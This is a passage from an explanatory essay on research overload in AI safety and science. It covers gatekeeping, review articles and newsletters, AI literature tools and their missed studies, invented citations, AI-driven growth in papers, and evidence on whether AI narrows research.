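A field can attract thousands of newcomers while the same few people decide who gets a job or a grant, and growth may make those people rely more on their friends. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing members for a new team, told Transformer it was much easier to take someone he already knew, because he had to vet strangers. Kidd's figures suggest that MATS takes about 100 people at a time. At a 4.3% acceptance rate, that means about 2,300 applications, and spending ten minutes on each would take almost 390 hours. Relying on a friend's recommendation takes much less time, just as relying on a familiar citation saves time for an overloaded reviewer.

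The two sides also agree that research has become too concentrated on a few topics. Wentworth says that people drift towards whatever gives quick results. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blames the popularity of mechanistic interpretability on the leaders of Anthropic and the funders around them. Both could be true, since a newcomer who needs a grant has good reason to pick a topic that gives quick results and already appeals to funders.

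Satisfying both sides is harder. Wentworth would like any physicists who join to form a mostly separate community, so that the present field doesn't draw them towards easier problems. That would probably make AI safety more insular. But opening the existing organisations to more outsiders would give those organisations even more applications to judge. Authors could help both sides by citing earlier work and saying what they have added, which would make it easier to judge strangers' work and spot friends' mistakes.

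How closed the field looks also depends on who counts as part of it. Transformer says effective altruists dominate AI safety, yet most safety papers at the big machine-learning conferences now come from outside the dedicated organisations. If those organisations ignore the outside papers, growth has produced a separate literature without making their own any more open.

### Other causes in effective altruism

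There is much less evidence about animal welfare, biosecurity and global priorities research (the study of how to do the most good). Debates about whether to grow or stay selective are also much easier to find in AI safety. However, a commenter on Raemon's post who had been to a few effective altruism conferences thought the whole movement was growing too fast. They said people at conferences in early 2022 were sending anyone interested in AI to LessWrong, and that complaints about falling quality on the Effective Altruism Forum began at about the same time as the surge in AI posts. In their view, both sites were taking in newcomers faster than they could absorb them.

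Effective altruists also play a larger role in some causes than in others. According to Transformer, they do only a small part of the work on animal welfare and global health, but they arrived early in AI safety and had the subject almost to themselves for nearly a decade. Someone can therefore spend a whole career in animal welfare without applying to an effective altruist funder. If the movement's own animal welfare groups became crowded or cliquish, most people in the field would hardly notice. In AI safety, effective altruist groups run many of the training programmes and fund much of the research, so a newcomer they turn away has fewer other places to go.

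## What do researchers use in place of reading everything, and does it work?

Researchers in a field too large to read rely on review articles, newsletters and well-read colleagues, and increasingly on AI systems that search for papers and summarise them. These systems can save days of work, but in tests on medical questions they missed many of the relevant studies. They also make papers easier to write, which adds to the amount there is to read.

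### Review articles

In a *systematic review*, researchers try to find every study of a narrow question and record how they searched, so we can estimate how much work they save their readers. Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, looked at four reviews with systematic searches, on vaping, physical activity, fertility treatment and breast reconstruction. The reviewers had checked the titles and abstracts of 11,904 records and kept 195, or one in 61. Someone who reads the finished reviews avoids nearly all of that sorting.

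The main drawback of a systematic review is that it takes 6 to 18 months. If a field grew as fast as the number of safety papers at the big machine-learning conferences did, its rate of publication would triple during an 18-month review.

Readers of a review also miss what the reviewers learned by writing it. Hauser (2025), in *The future of reviews*, recalls that the hard part of writing a first review was spotting patterns and gaps, and connecting studies that seemed unrelated. Hauser nevertheless thinks traditional reviews may stop being the usual way to synthesise research as AI tools improve.

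### Newsletters and colleagues

A newsletter comes out much faster than a review and takes little of its readers' time. The first year of Shah's Alignment Newsletter was worth the time he spent on it if it saved each subscriber about 50 minutes. But subscribers let one person choose what they hear about, and if they all see the same ten papers, they will probably cite the same ten. A newsletter can also stop when its editor gets tired or busy, as Larks's reviews did, while a team keeps the shallow reviews going.

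Colleagues can cover more of a field together if they read different papers. Suppose four people each read 250 of the 999 safety papers that the 2026 conferences had published before NeurIPS. If they divide the papers up, they cover all of them. If each picks at random, they cover about 68%, and if they all choose the same famous papers, they cover 25%.

Sharing the work also saves time. Reading the other 750 papers would take each person 375 hours, while listening to a five-minute summary of each paper would take about 62 hours. But a colleague's summary may leave out a weakness a careful reader would have noticed, and friends who agree about most things may overlook the same paper.

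Newcomers to a field often don't belong to its invisible college. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* that a language model might give outsiders some of what members get from each other, such as advice on designing experiments and on the field's unwritten rules. They didn't test this hypothesis.

### How an AI literature tool works

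A language model that works from memory can't know about papers newer than its training data, and it may invent references. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) found that 78 to 90% of the citations given by GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, were fabricated. Literature tools reduce this problem by finding real papers first and giving the model passages from them.

OpenScholar, the tool that Asai and colleagues built, draws on 45 million open-access papers. Software splits the papers in advance into about 234 million passages of up to 250 words and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its subject, much as Kirchner and colleagues did with alignment research. OpenScholar converts each question the same way and retrieves the 100 closest passages. It also searches for papers by keyword and searches academic sites on the web.

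This first search is fast but crude, because the software processed each passage separately from the question. A second model, a reranker, then scores each passage's relevance by processing it together with the question. OpenScholar keeps the highest-scoring passages, with at most three from any one paper.

A language model uses these passages to write an answer with citations. It then writes up to three comments on its own draft, for instance that the answer covers only one kind of experiment. If something is missing, it searches again and revises the answer. Finally, it checks that every claim that needs a citation has one.

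A relevant paper can drop out at any of these stages without the user noticing. Famous papers have an advantage because the keyword search returns the most-cited papers first and the reranking takes citations into account. A researcher who relies on such a tool may therefore end up with the same canon that an overloaded reader would have chosen. The model that wrote the answer also does the final check, so it could repeat its own misreading of a paper.

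### Useful answers, but missing studies

Asai and colleagues asked 16 scientists to compare OpenScholar's answers with 108 answers written by doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. The scientists preferred OpenScholar's answers 51% of the time with a small model the team had trained, and 70% of the time with GPT-4o. They preferred answers from GPT-4o without the search system about 32% of the time. OpenScholar also cited papers about as accurately as the human writers did.

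That is impressive, but the experts spent only about an hour on each answer, and a judge can prefer an answer without knowing which papers it left out. Nature Asia (2026), in a press release about the published version, reports that Asai and colleagues don't think such systems can fully automate research synthesis.

Lau and Golder measured what Elicit, a commercial research assistant, leaves out. In February and March 2025, they gave it the questions behind their four reviews. For each question, Elicit searched a database of over 126 million papers, picked the 500 that seemed most relevant and screened them against the review's criteria. The second column of the table counts every eligible study that either Elicit or the original reviewers found.

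| Review | Eligible studies | Found by reviewers | Found by Elicit | Share of Elicit's choices that were eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaping | 58 | 56 | 16 | 42% |
| Physical activity | 51 | 50 | 13 | 43% |
| Fertility treatment | 52 | 48 | 36 | 46% |
| Breast reconstruction | 45 | 41 | 16 | 36% |

Elicit found 39% of the eligible studies and the reviewers found 95%. Both figures are probably too high, because nobody could count the studies that neither found.

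Elicit left out 125 studies that the reviewers had included. It found 34 of these but rejected them. The other 91 weren't in its top 500 results, although 76 of them were in the database it searches. Most of the omissions therefore came from poor ranking, which a larger database wouldn't fix.

However, Elicit also found 11 eligible studies that the reviewers had missed, some of which weren't in the main medical databases. Its lists also contained much less irrelevant material. A reader had to look at between two and three of the papers it selected to find one eligible study, compared with 61 records in the original searches. That makes it a good way to find a few papers on an unfamiliar subject, but not to establish that nobody has tried an idea before.

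Elicit did even worse in *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search*, where it found 26 of the 106 studies included in four reviews about glaucoma. Newer versions may do better, since Lau and Golder describe the version they tested as based on GPT-3, a model from 2020.

Language models are better at sorting papers that somebody has already found. In *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap*, which covers two questions about liver disease, they recognised 82 to 93% of the relevant studies and rejected 95 to 99% of the others, but the reviews they wrote were weaker. The models in *Artificial intelligence for the science of evidence synthesis* took less than six seconds per article but missed more relevant studies than human screeners did.

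Estimates of the time saved vary widely. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* reports that AI cut 116 hours of screening, quality assessment and data extraction to about 10, with roughly 92% accuracy. But in a small randomised trial, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, people who used a language model to extract data from papers took about 23% less time than they did without one, and the difference could have been due to chance. A likely reason for the gap is how much of the work people still do themselves, since those who check everything the software produces will save far less time than those who trust it.

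A language model can also find a result that a whole community has overlooked. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that the model had found existing solutions. The claim embarrassed OpenAI, but a tool that finds existing solutions to supposedly open problems can save researchers months of work.

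### Invented references

Some authors now publish references that a language model has made up. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), Topaz and colleagues examined about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. The share of papers with such a reference rose about tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 by early 2026.

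This is a tiny share of the 125.6 million references they examined, but the true number may be much higher. Zhao and colleagues, whose study the same paper describes, estimate that authors added nearly 147,000 invented references to four large collections of papers in 2025.

Invented references also appear in computer science papers. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three leading conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports a rise from 3 invented references to 17 in a year at a conference on computing education.

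The preprint site arXiv rejects manuscripts with invented references more often than other manuscripts, but *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that 78.8% of invented references still get through. Their growth is also evidence that some authors cite papers without reading them, which is usually impossible to detect when the cited paper is real.

### Easier writing means more reading

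Kusumegi and colleagues examined 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They trained a detector to distinguish human-written abstracts from GPT-3.5 rewrites, and assumed that a scientist had started using language models in the month it first flagged one of their abstracts. Flagged scientists then posted 36% more papers on arXiv than similar unflagged scientists, 53% more on the biology site bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN, which mainly serves social scientists.

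Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that dating adoption from a scientist's first flagged paper can produce an apparent rise in output where none exists. The month before that paper can't contain a flagged paper, so it tends to have few papers or none. Output then appears to rise when it is only returning to normal. In their simplest model, a detector that flagged 30% of papers at random would make a scientist whose habits never changed look 43% more productive. When they replaced the detector with a search for the words "data", "paper" or "find", they got an effect as large as the original.

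Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accept that the problem is real but deny that it explains the whole increase. They flagged papers at random, at the same rate as the detector had. Scientists flagged by the real detector still had about 13 to 20% more output than the random flagging would predict. A more cautious comparison gave about 7%. They don't claim that language models caused the increase, because people may start using them when they are already busy. An estimate of 7 to 20% seems safer than the original figures, although it applies to models from 2024 and earlier.

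Language models have also made it harder to judge papers quickly. Kusumegi and colleagues found that among papers written without a model's help, those with more complex prose were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Among papers written with a model's help, those with more complex prose were less likely to. The researchers worry that reviewers who can no longer judge by the writing will rely more on an author's reputation or university, which would make it harder for unknown researchers to get attention.

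Machine-learning conferences were growing before ChatGPT appeared, so language models can't be the only cause of their current workload. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. ICLR received 19,797 for its 2026 conference, according to *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, a forum post by a user called root (2025). Peer reviewers reject most submissions, but NeurIPS still had 5,290 posters in 2025. Reading the papers behind them at half an hour each would take more than a working year.

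### New limits on AI-written papers

Review articles are meant to reduce how much researchers have to read, but computer scientists now have too many reviews as well. In October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* that its computer science section would consider reviews and position papers, which argue for an opinion, only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. 404 Media quotes arXiv as saying that language models had made papers "fast and easy to write", especially those without new results. arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of its existing rules. According to The Decoder, the limits don't affect ordinary research papers but could spread to other subjects.

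Readers should see fewer worthless reviews as a result, but they will wait longer for good ones, which is a loss in a field where a result can be out of date within months.

NeurIPS has tried to judge how authors wrote their papers. For its 2026 position papers, authors could use AI in their research, but had to write the paper largely themselves and use AI only for small tasks such as copy-editing. For 123 submissions, 12.7% of the total, NeurIPS decided to ask the authors for evidence that they had done so.

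Mathematicians face a different problem, because AI systems now produce results that may well be worth reading. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Earlier that year, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had presented only ten results. Many of the 722 manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results not checked this way could contain errors, according to The Next Web.

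Finding those errors will take experts. OpenAI attempted ten research-level problems and reported in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it was hard to tell whether such proofs were correct without expert review. At one day per manuscript, a specialist would need nearly three working years to check all 722. Lean can shorten this work by confirming that a proof is valid, but someone still has to decide whether the theorem means what it seems to mean and whether anyone needs to know it.

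### Do AI tools narrow what scientists study?

The best-known evidence that AI benefits individual scientists but narrows science comes from *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024). They analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They used a language model to classify papers by title and abstract, and its classifications agreed well with those of human experts. It identified 310,957 papers (0.75%) that had used AI methods.

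Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took 7.33 years on average to lead a project, compared with 8.70 for the others.

Hao and colleagues also measured the range of topics by representing each paper's subject as a list of numbers. They compared how widely these numbers spread in equally large random batches of AI papers and other papers, and found that the AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite each other, so researchers were following up the same work but building on each other's less. Hao and colleagues think scientists use AI mostly where there is already plenty of data, and neglect questions where there isn't.

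The 4.63% doesn't mean that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. AI papers are less than 1% of the total, and adding them doesn't reduce the range of topics that other papers cover. Science would narrow only if researchers gave up other topics in order to use AI, which this comparison can't show. Any set of papers that share a method, such as electron microscopy, might also cover less ground than papers in general.

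The benefits to individuals are also hard to attribute to AI, because productive scientists with large laboratories may be the first to try new tools. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they compared people with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish the cause. They also count techniques much older than chatbots as AI, such as principal component analysis, a common way of simplifying data. They describe their results for language models as preliminary.

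Results on other measures are more mixed. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) examined 1.1 million publications and found that almost 22% of AI papers were in the top tenth for combining existing knowledge in new ways, compared with under 10% of other papers. But AI papers were slightly less likely to introduce a new phrase. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used 38.9 million papers from medicine and social science and found that language models at first widened the range of topics in medicine but eventually narrowed it.

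*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the technical terms in random pairs of papers, using the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Topics in mathematics and physics stayed about as varied as before. Computer science papers became more alike, but had been doing so since 2015. Biomedical papers seemed to converge quickly after 2022, but most of the apparent narrowing disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases about things like licences and authors' contributions.

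### Would cheaper reading make researchers broader?

If AI tools make subjects easier to learn, Jones's theory predicts that researchers will learn more of them and work in smaller teams. But the tools might also make it easier for specialists to understand and work with each other, which in Becker and Murphy's model would lead people to specialise more.

Faster reading would also only delay the fall in coverage. In a field growing as fast as the number of safety papers at the big conferences, a tool that let people read ten times as fast would delay it by about three years. If the tool also helped people write more papers, the delay would be shorter.

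The most direct evidence that AI broadens reading comes from 246 million visits to arXiv papers. Kusumegi and colleagues compared visitors who came from Bing and Google before and after February 2023, when Bing added a chatbot. Bing's visitors began to open books 26% more often, and the papers they opened were slightly newer and less cited. Scientists who used language models to write also changed their citations slightly, citing works that were about four and a half months newer and had about 2% fewer citations. This is evidence against the fear that AI steers everyone to the same famous papers, although someone can cite less famous papers without leaving their speciality.

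The economist Joshua Gans has modelled AI as a tool that fills gaps between things people already know. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), moderately capable AI in his model makes familiar areas easier to work in, so scientists do more incremental research there. They choose more novel research only when AI becomes capable enough. If Gans is right, studies of early language models could be a poor guide to what later ones will do.

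Changes in team size are just as hard to interpret. Hao and colleagues found that teams on AI papers had 19% fewer members than other teams, as Jones would predict if each person could now cover more of the work. But the teams were smaller mainly because they had fewer junior scientists, and software may have taken over work those scientists used to do, such as data analysis. Meanwhile, Bekkerman and colleagues found that computer science teams in Asia began to grow faster after language models arrived.

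It may also be too early to see much change in how specialised researchers are. If breadth depends mostly on what people learn as students, as the Soviet episode suggests, any change would appear mainly among those who began their doctorates after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Many of them have not yet published enough for anyone to measure their breadth.
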